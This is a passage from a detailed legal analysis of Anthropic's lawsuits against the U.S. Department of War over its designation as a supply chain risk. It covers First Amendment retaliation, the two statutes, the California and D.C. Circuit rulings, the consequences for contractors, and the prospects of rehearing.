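The majority rejected the claim at the third element, writing that it could "discern no causal connection" between the advocacy and the exclusion. It relied mainly on the order of events. Anthropic had argued for limits on AI throughout 2024 and 2025, and the Department responded by using Claude more and awarding the company a large contract. In January 2026 Amodei published a long essay calling for "limits" and "safeguards" on AI weapons in democracies, and the Department kept negotiating. Hegseth acted only when Anthropic finally rejected the contract term.

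This is a good answer to the claim that Hegseth punished Anthropic for its general views on AI safety, which the Department had known about and tolerated for years. It is a much weaker answer to the claim that he punished the company for criticizing the Department, because that criticism was new. Newspapers began reporting the dispute in January, Amodei discussed AI weapons and surveillance with the *New York Times* on 12 February, and he publicly rejected the ultimatum on 26 February. That rejection was both Anthropic's final refusal and its most prominent criticism of the Department's demand. Hegseth announced the designation the next day, so the timing is consistent with a response to either the refusal or the criticism.

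At the start of its opinion, the D.C. Circuit majority describes the speech at issue even more narrowly, as "support for greater governmental regulation of AI technology". A retaliation claim based on that speech is easier to reject than the one Anthropic makes, which is about its public dispute with the Pentagon.

The ultimatum of 24 February gives the majority better support. Hegseth threatened the designation two days before Amodei's statement, so the statement cannot have prompted the threat. He also said the designation would depend on whether Anthropic accepted the term. But the ultimatum followed weeks of press coverage, which may already have influenced him.

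### What Hegseth, Trump and Michael wrote

According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic answers the majority in its petition by quoting three phrases from Hegseth's post of 27 February: "sanctimonious rhetoric", "defective altruism" and "ideology". "Defective altruism" plays on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long been interested in AI risk.

Katsas replied in the opinion that such rhetoric "seldom provides a sound basis" for judging whether an executive action is lawful. He also read the post as a complaint about a contract. Hegseth had called Anthropic's behavior a textbook case of "how not to do business" with the Pentagon, demanded "full, unrestricted access" for every lawful purpose, and accused the company of seeking a veto over military operations.

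Of the three phrases, "sanctimonious rhetoric" helps Anthropic most, because rhetoric is speech, and Hegseth accused the company of using it as cover while it tried to "strong-arm" the military. "Ideology" could refer to the restrictions or to the beliefs behind them. Hegseth's full expression for the third was "the Terms of Service of Anthropic's defective altruism", so he aimed that insult at the contract. He also called Anthropic's conduct "virtue-signaling", which means displaying one's morals to an audience, and promised to replace Claude with a "more patriotic service".

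President Trump's post an hour earlier is also mixed evidence. Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" run by people with no idea of the real world, which suggests hostility to its politics. But his specific complaint was that it had tried to make the Department "obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution". Anthropic's petition recounts Trump's order as background. Trump's post is less direct evidence than Hegseth's because Hegseth made the Section 4713 determination, although Hegseth said he was acting "in conjunction with" the President's order.

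*Anthropic and First Amendment Retaliation* (Calvert, 2026) argued in March that both posts would probably help the company if its allegations proved true. Calvert also described the government as punishing Anthropic because the company "refused to compromise its views and values", a phrase that applies equally to its speech and its refusal.

Courts sometimes discount what politicians say. In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on travel from several mostly Muslim countries despite the President's earlier remarks about Muslims, partly because its text was neutral and it rested on a security review. Hegseth's insults are harder to set aside because he put them in the same post as his order to designate the company. Anthropic lists that post among the decisions it asked the D.C. Circuit to review.

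A recent D.C. Circuit precedent also favors Anthropic. In *Media Matters for America v. Paxton* (2025), the court upheld an injunction against the Texas attorney general, who had opened an investigation of a media watchdog after it published critical reporting on X. The evidence of his motive included his public attacks on the group. Anthropic's opening brief marked *Media Matters* as one of the cases it chiefly relied on.

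The Michael memorandum is better evidence than either post because it was the Department's formal explanation rather than an angry public message. Michael wrote that Anthropic had "opted to publicly spat with DoW" and was using the negotiations for its "own public relations". He listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk level had risen. In its First Amendment discussion, as Reason reproduced it, the majority responds to Hegseth's post but does not mention these passages. They don't prove that publicity was the main reason, since Michael listed the contract terms first, but they make it difficult to say that speech played no part.

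### How Judge Lin found retaliation

Lin relied on all three documents and on their timing. In her order for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, she called the references to Anthropic's viewpoint and public stance "direct evidence" that speech was a substantial motive. She also asked why Hegseth had announced the penalty on social media before the formal process began, which she thought made little sense unless he wanted to make a public example of a critic.

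She read "strong-arm" as an accusation that Anthropic was applying public pressure. She saw little else that could count as strong-arming, because the private emails had been respectful and Amodei had offered to help the Department change suppliers. This reading is plausible for Hegseth's post but less so for Trump's, which ties the word directly to the terms of service.

Lin found that speech was a motive, so she required the government to show that it would have taken the same steps without the speech. The government answered that if Anthropic had refused the term without speaking publicly, the Department "still would have assessed the same risk". Lin was not persuaded, because the two usage restrictions had been in place for two years while the Department cleared the company for secret work and praised its product. She found no sign in the record that anyone distrusted Anthropic until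 the dispute became public. The government pointed to one email in which Michael mentioned "trust", but he had been asking Anthropic to trust the Department.

After dropping its claim that Anthropic could interfere with deployed models, the government was left with the argument that the Department "cannot trust Anthropic to ensure the integrity of its models". It based this argument partly on the company's hostility in the press. Lin regarded this as indirectly punishing speech, because the Department was justifying the designation with distrust that arose from Anthropic's criticism.

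The government can reasonably reply that the First Amendment allows courts to use a person's words as evidence of motive or intent, as the Supreme Court held in *Wisconsin v. Mitchell* (1993). If a supplier's chief executive announced that he would sabotage any weapon he disapproved of, the Pentagon could surely act on it. But Amodei had said nothing like that. His criticism showed that he disagreed with the Department, which is poor evidence that he would secretly damage its systems.

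In California the government also cited a leaked message in which Amodei told his staff that a safety arrangement between the Pentagon and OpenAI was "safety theater". That is much harsher and might worry any customer. However, the government's index dates the news report of the message to 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the determination, and Lin found nothing to suggest that officials knew of the message earlier.

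Lin also had to explain why the Department would keep negotiating with a company it was punishing for its speech. She concluded that officials were trying to reach a deal by email while making an example of Anthropic in public. She distinguished *American Federation of Government Employees v. Trump* (2026), in which the Ninth Circuit had rejected a retaliation claim about an executive order. In that case, the hostile remarks appeared in talking points that accompanied the order, and the government had a legitimate security reason for issuing it. In Anthropic's case, the hostile language was in the orders themselves.

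### The test for government contractors

The government has more freedom to respond to the speech of people who work for it than to that of the general public. In *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), a school board had fired a teacher for criticizing it in a letter to a newspaper. The Supreme Court told judges to weigh the teacher's interest in speaking on public matters against the government's interest in running its services efficiently. The Court extended this balancing test to contractors in *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), which involved a trash hauler who lost his county contract after criticizing the commissioners.

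Lin held that *Pickering* did not apply, because the government had gone well beyond managing its own contracts. It had barred Anthropic from every federal agency and told private companies to stop dealing with it even on work unrelated to the military. *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, Parloff's (2026) live blog of the 30 July hearing, reports that the government's lawyer conceded that *Pickering* does not cover actions outside contractual relationships.

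She then applied the test anyway and reached the same result. Anthropic's speech was about the proper limits on the government's use of AI, a matter of public concern, and had been a substantial motive for the measures. Lin accepted that the government's interest in national security deserves deference, but found that the measures far exceeded what a hypothetical risk of sabotage could justify. The Department's own conduct, including Hegseth's threat to compel supply and its later interest in Anthropic's Mythos model, also contradicted its stated fear. She noted that the government's lawyer would not say whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the President would violate the First Amendment.

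*Pickering* fits the Section 4713 exclusion more naturally, because that exclusion covers only the Department's contracts and subcontracts. The D.C. Circuit majority did not need to apply the test because it found no causal link. If the full court disagreed about causation, it might have to weigh the Department's interests. The Department could argue that a supplier that negotiates through the press is hard to work with during a war. That would be a fair reason to end the relationship, but a much weaker reason to forbid other contractors from using Claude in military work.

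### Why the two courts disagreed

The courts were reviewing different measures. Lin was judging a designation as well as two broader measures, Trump's order to every agency and Hegseth's ban on commercial activity. The broader measures look more like punishment because they had so little to do with military systems. A judge could find that a ban stopping the National Endowment for the Arts from using Claude was retaliation and still think the Department had an honest reason to remove Claude from military networks.

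The statutory definition of a supply chain risk does not determine Hegseth's motive, but it affects how believable his stated reason is. Lin found no valid security ground for the designation, which made a retaliatory motive more likely. Katsas and Rao had already found that Claude met the broader definition in Section 4713, so they had a lawful explanation for the designation.

The two courts considered much of the same evidence, although Lin could also use the government's statements in her own court, including its retreat to the argument about trust. The legal tests differ mostly in wording. The more important difference was how far each court took the analysis. The majority stopped after finding no causal connection, so it never required the Department to prove that it would have acted anyway.

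Both courts treated the answer as clear. Lin ruled without a trial, which meant finding that no reasonable factfinder could side with the government, while the majority saw no causal link. It is hard to share either court's confidence, because posts and a memorandum complain about both the contract and the publicity. The full court could instead accept that speech was one motive and then ask whether the Department had shown that it would have excluded Anthropic regardless.

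### A silent refuser and a vocal critic

The Department would almost certainly have stopped buying from a vendor that refused the "all lawful uses" term but never discussed it publicly, since Hegseth's January policy required the term in every AI contract. It is less clear that the Department would also have declared that vendor a security risk. Hegseth's ultimatum suggests that it would, because he tied the designation to the refusal, but the two quiet years before the dispute and Michael's complaints about the press suggest that it might not. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Department's other vendors had never raised the same concerns, so there is no real example to settle the question.

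The evidence suggests that the Department would not have sanctioned a vendor that criticized it as loudly as Anthropic did but signed the contract. On 24 February, after weeks of bad publicity, Hegseth offered Anthropic the chance to avoid sanctions by signing, and Michael was still seeking a deal on 4 March. Lin concluded that signing would not have prevented the sanctions. She thought the government had conceded this by arguing, in a later filing, that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract said. Her inference is doubtful, because the filing describes a risk that a signature would not remove but gives little evidence of what Hegseth would have done if Anthropic had signed.

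Anthropic's claim could succeed even if the Department would have spared a vendor that criticized it but accepted the term. Speech can be a decisive cause without being enough by itself. If the Department would also have spared a vendor that refused the term without criticizing the Department, then it excluded Anthropic for doing both, and the speech made the difference. The case therefore depends mainly on how the Department would have treated a silent refuser. Anthropic must show that its speech was a motive, but once it does, any remaining doubt about the treatment of a silent refuser counts against the Department.

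## The California ruling on the other designation

Judge Lin struck down the Section 3252 designation in August, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the Section 4713 exclusion in September. Both rulings can be correct readings of their statutes, because Section 3252, the older law, defines the risk more narrowly. The rulings are harder to reconcile on the constitutional claims.

### Two laws with the same label

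In 2010, Congress passed what is now Section 3252 out of concern that "the globalization of the information technology industry" had left the Department open to attacks on its systems and networks. Under this law, a supply chain risk exists if "an adversary" may sabotage a national-security system, maliciously add an unwanted function to it or "otherwise subvert" it. The adversary's aim must be to spy on the system or to "deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" it. In its 2012 instructions, the Department described the danger as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements".

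The 2018 law keeps much of this wording but has "any person" instead of "an adversary" and "manipulate" instead of "subvert". The table compares the two laws as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California and the D.C. Circuit described them.

| | Section 3252 (2010) | Section 4713 (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct counts | An "adversary" who may sabotage or otherwise "subvert" a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
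| What the agency may do | Exclude a supplier from the Department's national-security systems, including as a subcontractor | Bar a supplier of information technology from the agency's contracts and from subcontracts for the agency's work |
| What process it owes the supplier | No hearing beforehand under the statute, though the Constitution may require one | Notice and a chance to respond beforehand, unless an urgent security need justifies a delay |
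| Which court reviews it | A federal district court, with a right of appeal | Only the D.C. Circuit |

Lin thought Congress omitted an advance hearing from Section 3252 because most hostile adversaries are foreign and have no due process rights. The law's safeguards mostly operate inside the government. The Secretary must consult procurement officials, find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and explain to congressional committees which alternatives he considered. The Department's regulations add a risk assessment by the Under Secretary of Defense for Intelligence.

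### The three actions before Judge Lin

Lin's 59-page order of 27 August covers the Section 3252 designation and Trump's instruction to every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. It also covers Hegseth's post on X, in which he ordered the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic.

The ban on contractors was the easiest to strike down, because the government conceded that no statute authorized it. Its lawyers argued that Hegseth could not have meant what he wrote, since he had no power to order it. Lin answered that Hegseth had announced the ban as effective immediately and had never withdrawn it. The Department could also enforce it quietly, by denying further work to companies that ignored it. Several law firms had already warned clients about their dealings with Anthropic.

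To rule on the designation, Lin had to decide whether a supplier's contract terms could make it an adversary intent on subversion. Michael wrote in his memorandum that Anthropic was seeking "an operational veto" through its restrictive terms, and that this met the definition in Section 3252. Lin disagreed, holding that the statute is aimed at "covert acts or hacks, not overt, public positions regarding contract terms".

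The government also argued that Anthropic's hostility made future sabotage more likely. That theory fits the statute better, because the statute plainly covers sabotage, but Lin found nothing linking stubborn negotiation to sabotage. If a supplier became an adversary whenever the Secretary found it arrogant or hard to trust, she reasoned, the definition would no longer limit him, and he could avoid the ordinary protections for contractors the government wants to exclude. She did not hold that an American company can never be an adversary, so the Department could still use Section 3252 against a domestic supplier if it had evidence of planned sabotage.

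Lin also found procedural failures. Hegseth had sent six identical notices to congressional committees without discussing any alternative to exclusion. The risk assessment came from Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, although the regulations assign that job to the Under Secretary for Intelligence. Michael explained that his office had taken over AI risk assessments after reorganizations in 2025, but he did not say that the Department had changed the rule. The choice of official matters because Michael was leading the contract negotiations, whereas an intelligence official would have brought an outside view.

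The government called these errors harmless. Lin replied that Hegseth might have changed his mind with fuller information, and that Congress's silence did not show what it would have done if he had briefed it properly.

She also found the designation arbitrary and its stated reasons apparently pretextual. The government relied on *Biden v. Texas* (2022), in which the Supreme Court allowed officials to reconsider a policy even though they already preferred a particular outcome. Lin pointed out that the agency in that case had spent six weeks reconsidering its policy, while Michael finished his assessment one business day after Hegseth's post. She thought Anthropic's case was closer to *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), in which the Supreme Court rejected the official reason for adding a citizenship question to the census because it was contrived.

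Lin also ruled for Anthropic on its free speech and due process claims. Those rulings led to another statutory holding, under 5 U.S.C. § 558, which forbids agencies to impose sanctions or issue orders without legal authority. MeriTalk reported that eight agencies besides the Pentagon, including the Treasury and the State Department, had ordered an end to their use of Anthropic's products. The agencies described this as "internal IT housekeeping". Lin held that they were carrying out an unconstitutional instruction from the President and therefore lacked lawful authority for their orders.

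### What the government won

Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had acted *ultra vires*, meaning beyond the powers the Constitution or Congress gave him. The Supreme Court held in *Dalton v. Specter* (1994) that a president who exceeds a statute does not automatically violate the Constitution. Anthropic had mentioned four procurement statutes only in passing, and Lin found that this did not show that Trump had clearly exceeded his power. The loss made little practical difference, because she relied on other constitutional grounds to block the agencies from carrying out the same instruction.

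Five agencies defeated the Section 558 claim: Health and Human Services, Commerce, Veterans Affairs, the Securities and Exchange Commission and NASA. All five had taken steps against Anthropic's products, but the record did not show that they had made final decisions. They still lost on the speech and due process claims. The agencies that had taken no relevant action won on every claim.

### The relief

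Lin declared the government's actions unlawful, vacated the Section 3252 designation and the ban on contractors, and permanently barred the agencies from carrying out Trump's and Hegseth's directives, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. She also set aside other agencies' orders implementing the President's instruction.

The government had asked Lin to send the designation back to the Department for reconsideration while leaving it in force, as the D.C. Circuit did in *Hesai* and its terrorist-designation cases. She refused because the errors in those cases were only procedural, whereas Hegseth had also misapplied the statute. She noted that the government had been under her preliminary injunction for five months without showing any harm from it.

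The judge added a permanent injunction because vacating the designation would not stop agencies from carrying out Trump's instruction again. Anthropic had also given unrebutted evidence that it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defense contractors and other Department-related customers if the measures returned.

The judgment bars the Department from using the Section 3252 designation to end its contracts with Anthropic. The Department may still end them by lawful means, and it does not have to use Claude.

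### The appeals in the Ninth Circuit

The government had already appealed an earlier ruling in the California case to the Ninth Circuit. On 26 March Lin issued a preliminary injunction against the same three actions, but suspended it for a week so that the government could appeal. The Justice Department filed its notice of appeal on 2 April, as Bloomberg Government's *DOJ to Appeal Court Order Halting Trump’s Ban on Anthropic AI* (2026) reported. The department did not ask the Ninth Circuit for an emergency stay, so the injunction took effect.

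On 22 April the government asked the Ninth Circuit to put that appeal, No. 26-2011, on hold until the D.C. Circuit had ruled, because the two cases raised overlapping issues. The Ninth Circuit agreed and told the government to file a motion within 21 days after the D.C. case was resolved, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reports. The motion was due on 16 October if the D.C. panel's decision of 25 September resolved the case, but the 21 days have not begun if the case remains unresolved while Anthropic seeks a rehearing. The Clearinghouse listed the appeal as ongoing in October.

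The August judgment probably needs a separate appeal. In *Grupo Mexicano v. Alliance Bond Fund* (1999), the Supreme Court described the general rule that an appeal against a preliminary injunction becomes moot once the trial court issues a permanent one. The government normally has 60 days to appeal a district court's judgment, which would have given it until 26 October if the time ran from 27 August. It is unclear whether the government appealed. Lin refused its request to suspend the permanent injunction for seven days, and it is unclear whether a higher court has since suspended the judgment.

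### Why the panel had "no quarrel" with the ruling

Soon after the August judgment, Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that its victory should carry weight there, and the government urged the court to reject that argument (Miller, 2026, *Anthropic touts district court win in appellate blacklisting fight*). The majority avoided directly contradicting Lin by writing that it had "no quarrel" with her conclusions under the narrower definition. Katsas and Rao could accept that Anthropic was not an adversary likely to subvert military systems and still hold that it manipulated Claude by training limits into it.

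The same distinction limits the America First Policy Institute's response to Lin's ruling. The institute argues that a vendor can be a risk without intending sabotage. That does not rebut her reading of "subvert", but it fits the majority's reading of "manipulate".

The change of verb is also a problem for Henderson. She limits "manipulate" in the 2018 law to deceptive, subversive acts, which gives it almost the same meaning as "subvert" in the 2010 law. Congress could have kept the older word if it had wanted that meaning. Her best reply is that Congress kept "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", which suggests that it still had hostile acts in mind and was mainly widening the range of people who might commit them.

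The panel was free to disagree with Lin regardless. The Supreme Court noted in *Camreta v. Greene* (2011) that a district judge's decision does not bind other judges, or even the same judge in a different case.

In principle, Anthropic could ask the court to give the California ruling more than persuasive weight. Under the doctrine of issue preclusion, a party that has lost an issue in one case usually cannot reargue it against the same opponent in another. In *United States v. Stauffer Chemical* (1984), the Supreme Court used the doctrine to stop the Environmental Protection Agency from rearguing a legal question against a company after losing to that company on the same question in another part of the country.

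But the issue has to be the same in both cases, and the meaning of "supply chain risk" clearly is not. Whether the Department had time to give notice is much closer to being the same issue, although the government could answer that Section 4713 has its own urgency exception and covers more of the Department's technology. The motive for the sanctions is harder to treat as the same issue, because Lin considered it for a group of measures, two of which were much broader than the exclusion. If Anthropic did not make this argument to the panel, it would also be late, since parties ordinarily cannot raise new arguments in a petition for rehearing.

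### Whether the two rulings conflict

The petition's claim of a conflict with the California ruling is weak, because Rule 40 does not list a conflict with a district court as a ground for full-court rehearing. Anthropic can still cite Lin's ruling as evidence that the case raises important questions on which judges disagree.

A Ninth Circuit decision upholding Lin's ruling could create the kind of conflict the rule recognizes, but only if it was authoritative and answered a legal question that the D.C. panel had answered differently. An unpublished decision would probably not be enough, because the Ninth Circuit does not treat those as precedent. A published decision that relied only on Section 3252 would not create a conflict either, since the panel has already said it does not dispute that result.

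The Ninth Circuit could decide much of the case on statutory grounds. Courts usually avoid constitutional questions when they can, and Lin gave statutory reasons for striking down both the designation and the ban on contractors. Her ruling against Trump's instruction rests on the Constitution, so the Ninth Circuit would probably have to rule on speech or due process to uphold it. Even then, the government could argue that an order to every federal agency raises different questions from an exclusion limited to the Department's own supply chain.

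The clearest conflict would arise if a court held that the Department had to give Anthropic a hearing before designating it in March, because the D.C. Circuit majority held that a later hearing was enough for an exclusion the Department imposed on the same day. On speech, the two courts applied similar tests and mostly disagreed about what the evidence proved, which is less likely to count as a conflict over the law.

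Anthropic can make the due process argument without waiting for the Ninth Circuit. Lin based much of her reasoning on D.C. Circuit decisions, including *Hesai* and *National Council*. She found "no principled basis" for treating a Section 3252 designation differently from the designations in those cases. If she read them correctly, the panel's decision conflicts with its own court's precedent, which is a ground for full-court rehearing under Rule 40. Her ruling is therefore more useful to Anthropic as a reading of D.C. Circuit law than as a conflicting decision from California.

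A Ninth Circuit ruling for Anthropic could still matter if it came before the D.C. Circuit acted on the petition, because federal appellate rules would let Anthropic notify the court of the ruling by letter. If it came later, Anthropic could use it in the Supreme Court, which often takes cases to settle disagreements between appeals courts. A reversal would take away Anthropic's California victory and give the government a second appellate decision to cite.

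## What the exclusion does while the petition is pending

The Section 4713 exclusion stays in force until Hegseth withdraws it or a court suspends it or sets it aside. It covers the Department's own contracts and, in the D.C. Circuit's words, "subcontracts that use the supplier to perform work for the agency". The September ruling lets the Pentagon continue removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defense work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

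### Who may use Claude

Judge Lin's August ruling removed the two broader measures: Trump's order to other agencies and Hegseth's ban on any military "contractor, supplier, or partner" dealing with Anthropic (quoted in Michigan Public, *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic*, 2026). The Pentagon may still reject Claude (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026).

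Unless a higher court has suspended Lin's judgment, the position is as follows.

| Who wants to use Claude | Allowed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The Department, under its own contracts | No | The Section 4713 exclusion |
| A contractor or subcontractor, in work for the Department | No | The Section 4713 exclusion |
| The same company, in work for other customers | Yes | The exclusion does not cover this work, and Lin struck down Hegseth's wider ban |
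| Another federal agency | Yes | The exclusion covers only the Department, and Lin blocked agencies from carrying out Trump's order |

Officials' statements have made the exclusion hard to follow. On 2 September Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that Anthropic and the government were "in tune together", according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026). The next day Michael posted that Anthropic was "still a designated supply chain risk", both for the Department and for the companies that supply the military. His post was accurate if he meant those companies' military work, but a contractor could easily have read it as a revival of the wider ban. A week after the post, he called the D.C. Circuit case "the more important one" of the two, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*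 (2026).

Hegseth's February directive led to the Section 4713 determination, and Lin barred the Department from carrying out that directive. Simona Grossi, a law professor who supported Anthropic in California, told FedScoop that the government would have to explain how it could enforce the determination without violating the injunction against the directive. The government has a good answer, because Congress allowed only the D.C. Circuit to review actions under Section 4713.

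### A contractor with military and civilian customers

Suppose a small software company uses Claude to write code. It maintains a parts-tracking system for the Army, works as a subcontractor on an Air Force project, sells scheduling software to hospitals and runs a database for the Department of Energy.

The company may not use Claude for the Army or Air Force work. The Air Force project is still work for the Department, even though the company is a subcontractor. The company may use Claude for the hospitals, and for the Energy Department if that agency's contract allows it.

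Shared code is a harder case, for example if the company writes a calendar tool with Claude for the hospitals and later adds it to the Army's system. The company could argue that it never used Claude "to perform work for" the Army, and that finished code does not put the model itself into a military network. A cautious Army official might still object because the code would end up in a military system.

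Amodei has said that the exclusion applies only to Claude's use "as a direct part of contracts" with the Department. On that reading, a contractor could use Claude for its payroll but not to summarize technical notes from an Army meeting. Anthropic has an interest in a narrow reading, so a contractor would be unwise to rely on Amodei's statement alone.

A careful company would give its military teams separate tools, record where it had used Claude, and ask the contracting officer in writing about shared code. For a small firm, that could cost more than switching to another model for everything. Anthropic can therefore lose civilian business that the exclusion does not legally affect. Capital Brief reported that defense technology companies were dropping Claude soon after Hegseth's announcement, when his wider ban was still in place. Grossi warned that other companies might also avoid Anthropic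 for fear of becoming "the administration's next target".

### Why the panel refused a stay

In March, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit for a stay, which would have suspended the exclusion until the court ruled. Under *Nken v. Holder* (2009), judges consider whether the challenger has made a "strong showing" that it is likely to win, whether it will suffer irreparable harm without a stay, whether a stay would injure the other side, and what the public interest requires. Judges treat the last two questions as one when the other side is the government.

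The panel refused on 8 April without assessing who was likely to win. It compared the harm to each side and found that the balance favored the government.

The D.C. Circuit accepted that Anthropic would "likely suffer some degree of irreparable harm". It found that the company could not recover its financial losses even if it won the case. Courts do not usually treat lost money as irreparable, because the winner can often recover it later.

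The panel also treated the company's constitutional injuries as mainly financial. It reasoned that an earlier hearing would have helped Anthropic only as a way to save its contracts, and that the company had not shown the exclusion stopped it from speaking. The point about speech is debatable, because a plurality of the Supreme Court wrote in *Elrod v. Burns* (1976) that losing First Amendment freedoms even briefly is an irreparable injury. Still, Anthropic had kept criticizing the Department in public, which made such a loss hard to show.

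Among the government's interests, the panel gave most weight to the war. It wrote that a stay would force the military to keep dealing with "an unwanted vendor of critical AI services" during a major conflict. It noted that the Department depended on Anthropic for updates to a model with built-in safeguards, and that the two had recently disagreed about which military uses the existing policy allowed. It also cited the collapse of their relationship, including Amodei's description of some of the Department's statements as "just straight up lies". The panel weighed these concerns against what it called "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company".

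The panel probably overstated how much a stay would have forced on the Department. Anthropic accepted that the Department could stop buying Claude, and a stay would not have changed that. A stay would mainly have let other contractors use Claude in military work, and the Department could have restricted that use through individual contracts. But negotiating those restrictions during a war would have taken time, and the panel was reluctant to impose that burden before deciding the case.

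When the April order was issued, it was also unclear how it interacted with the preliminary injunction Lin had granted in California 13 days earlier. The Volokh Conspiracy wrote that day that it was still trying to work this out.

### The evidence of lost business

Anthropic's most visible loss is its cancelled agreement with the Department, worth up to $200 million. The D.C. Circuit found that the company had also documented "some potentially significant financial losses", particularly if other agencies copied the Pentagon. In California, Anthropic submitted evidence that the full set of measures, not just this exclusion, put at least half of its defense-related revenue at risk.

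The panel also pointed to evidence that the dispute had helped Anthropic's business. Amodei had told customers that the "vast majority" of them would be unaffected. He had told his staff that the public saw the company as "the heroes" and that its app had reached second place in the App Store. The panel quoted a trade publication's suggestion that giving up the $200 million might be excellent marketing. New consumer subscriptions may offset Anthropic's financial losses, but they do not make up for its exclusion from the defense market, where a competitor that wins a contract may keep it for years.

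The loss of other agencies' business now looks less serious than it did in April. Several agencies followed the Pentagon at first, but then Lin's injunction took effect. The Federal Communications Commission ordered Claude in May and again in July, according to FedScoop, and the Energy Department's top technology official said that "everybody wants" it. These purchases suggest that the damage is mostly confined to defense work, though they do not show how much of that work Anthropic has lost.

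### How far the Department has replaced Claude

In March the military was still using Claude in Iran, where Palantir's Maven system helped find and rank targets. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month just to begin moving those operations to other models, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

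According to Vincent's article on the military's classified systems, Michael told reporters on 10 September that the Department's move off Anthropic's products was "about 90%" complete. He said that Maven and Palantir's other work had switched months earlier and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. The Department was slightly late, because its 180-day deadline for removing the products had passed in the first days of September.

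Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, went further on 11 October, saying in a television interview that Claude had "already been replaced" with no effect on operations (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). He said the replacements included models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, and models whose weights anyone can download, such as Nvidia's Nemotron. Both men have reasons to describe the change as smooth, since Michael led the failed negotiations and Palantir sells the ability to switch between models. But they agree that the military no longer depends on Claude.

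It is harder to tell whether the new models are better. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's models and found xAI's Grok much faster than either. Another US official told Vincent that Claude could do in 20 minutes at home what took four hours on government systems. But the official blamed the limits of the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform, such as users being unable to build agents on it, so the comparison is weak evidence about the models themselves.

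Michael also said that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of what happened with Anthropic, because the leading developer changes so often. That is a good reason to buy from several companies, but it doesn't justify excluding one of them. With several suppliers, the Department could switch models if one refused a task, which would make Anthropic's restrictions much less dangerous than when Claude was the only choice.

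### Mythos and the government's continued interest

FedScoop cites press reports from April and June that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Department, had been using Anthropic's Mythos model after the exclusion. It is unclear whether the agency still uses it. Lin counted the use of Mythos against the government, and Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, called the government's position contradictory.

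Civilian purchases are weaker evidence against the exclusion than the NSA's reported use, because an agency can reasonably accept a model for office work that it would not want in a weapons system. The NSA is part of the Department, and Hegseth excluded all of Anthropic's products from the whole Department. The Department could answer that specialists can safely study or use a powerful model under close control, but then a narrower exclusion would probably have worked too.

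Anthropic's relations with the government outside the Pentagon have not been consistently friendly either. In June the government ordered Anthropic to suspend two of its models, Constantin reported. By early December, no settlement with the Department or withdrawal of the designation had been made public.

### Whether the June memorandum makes exclusion less necessary

A June 2026 presidential memorandum addresses one of the dangers Michael described. According to Constantin, it bars vendors from disabling, degrading or modifying a model that military personnel depend on unless the government approves first. The rule could therefore count as a less intrusive measure than exclusion.

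The memorandum is a reasonable substitute for exclusion if the worry is that a supplier will openly withdraw or change a model during an operation. Requiring approval would also give the Department more control over updates, which it already tests before use. The rule applies to vendors generally, so it treats the power to alter a model as an industry-wide problem, much as Anthropic does.

The memorandum would do less about the other risks. A company willing to sabotage a model secretly would be unlikely to ask for permission, and an official could approve an update without noticing a hidden flaw. A ban on changes also wouldn't remove the refusals Anthropic has already trained into an approved version. The majority relied heavily on those refusals, so the memorandum addresses Michael's original fears better than it addresses the reasoning the panel upheld.

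The memorandum also came three months after Hegseth's original determination, and courts normally judge an agency's decision on the information it had at the time. The memorandum would matter more if the full court sent the exclusion back to the Department, because Hegseth would then have to explain why a rule the President considered suitable for other vendors was not enough for Anthropic.

### What a grant of rehearing would change for contractors

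If the full court agreed to rehear the case, it would cancel the panel's judgment but not the exclusion. The software company in the example would still have to keep Claude out of its Army and Air Force work, and could still use it for the hospitals.

Anthropic could ask the full court for a new stay, and the balance of harms has shifted since April. The Department has replaced Claude in Maven, so suspending the exclusion would no longer leave a major targeting system dependent on an unwanted supplier. A vote to rehear the case would also suggest that most of the active judges took Anthropic's arguments seriously, although it would not show that they expected the company to win. The government has suggested that 41 U.S.C. § 1327 gives the court no power to suspend an exclusion. The D.C. Circuit left that question open in April because it had already decided to refuse the stay, but the full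 court would have to answer it before granting one.

Even a stay would not restore Anthropic's old position. The Department could keep buying from Anthropic's competitors and insist on "any lawful use" terms in new contracts. A stay would suspend the exclusion for contractors, but any separate ban in their own agreements would still apply, and a later ruling could reinstate the exclusion. A company that had spent months moving its military work to another model would have little reason to return to Claude before a final decision.

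## How likely the full court is to rehear the case

Contractors will see no change unless the full court agrees to rehear the case, which it seldom does. The D.C. Circuit usually hears no more than a few cases en banc a year, while its panels decide hundreds. Anthropic's chances are much better than that ratio suggests, because most petitions come from parties who lost before a unanimous panel. Since 2025, the full court has also intervened several times after a panel sided with the Trump administration.

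### The eleven judges

The D.C. Circuit had eleven active judges on 4 August 2026, according to the list in *Climate United Fund v. Citibank* (2026). Democratic presidents appointed seven of them.

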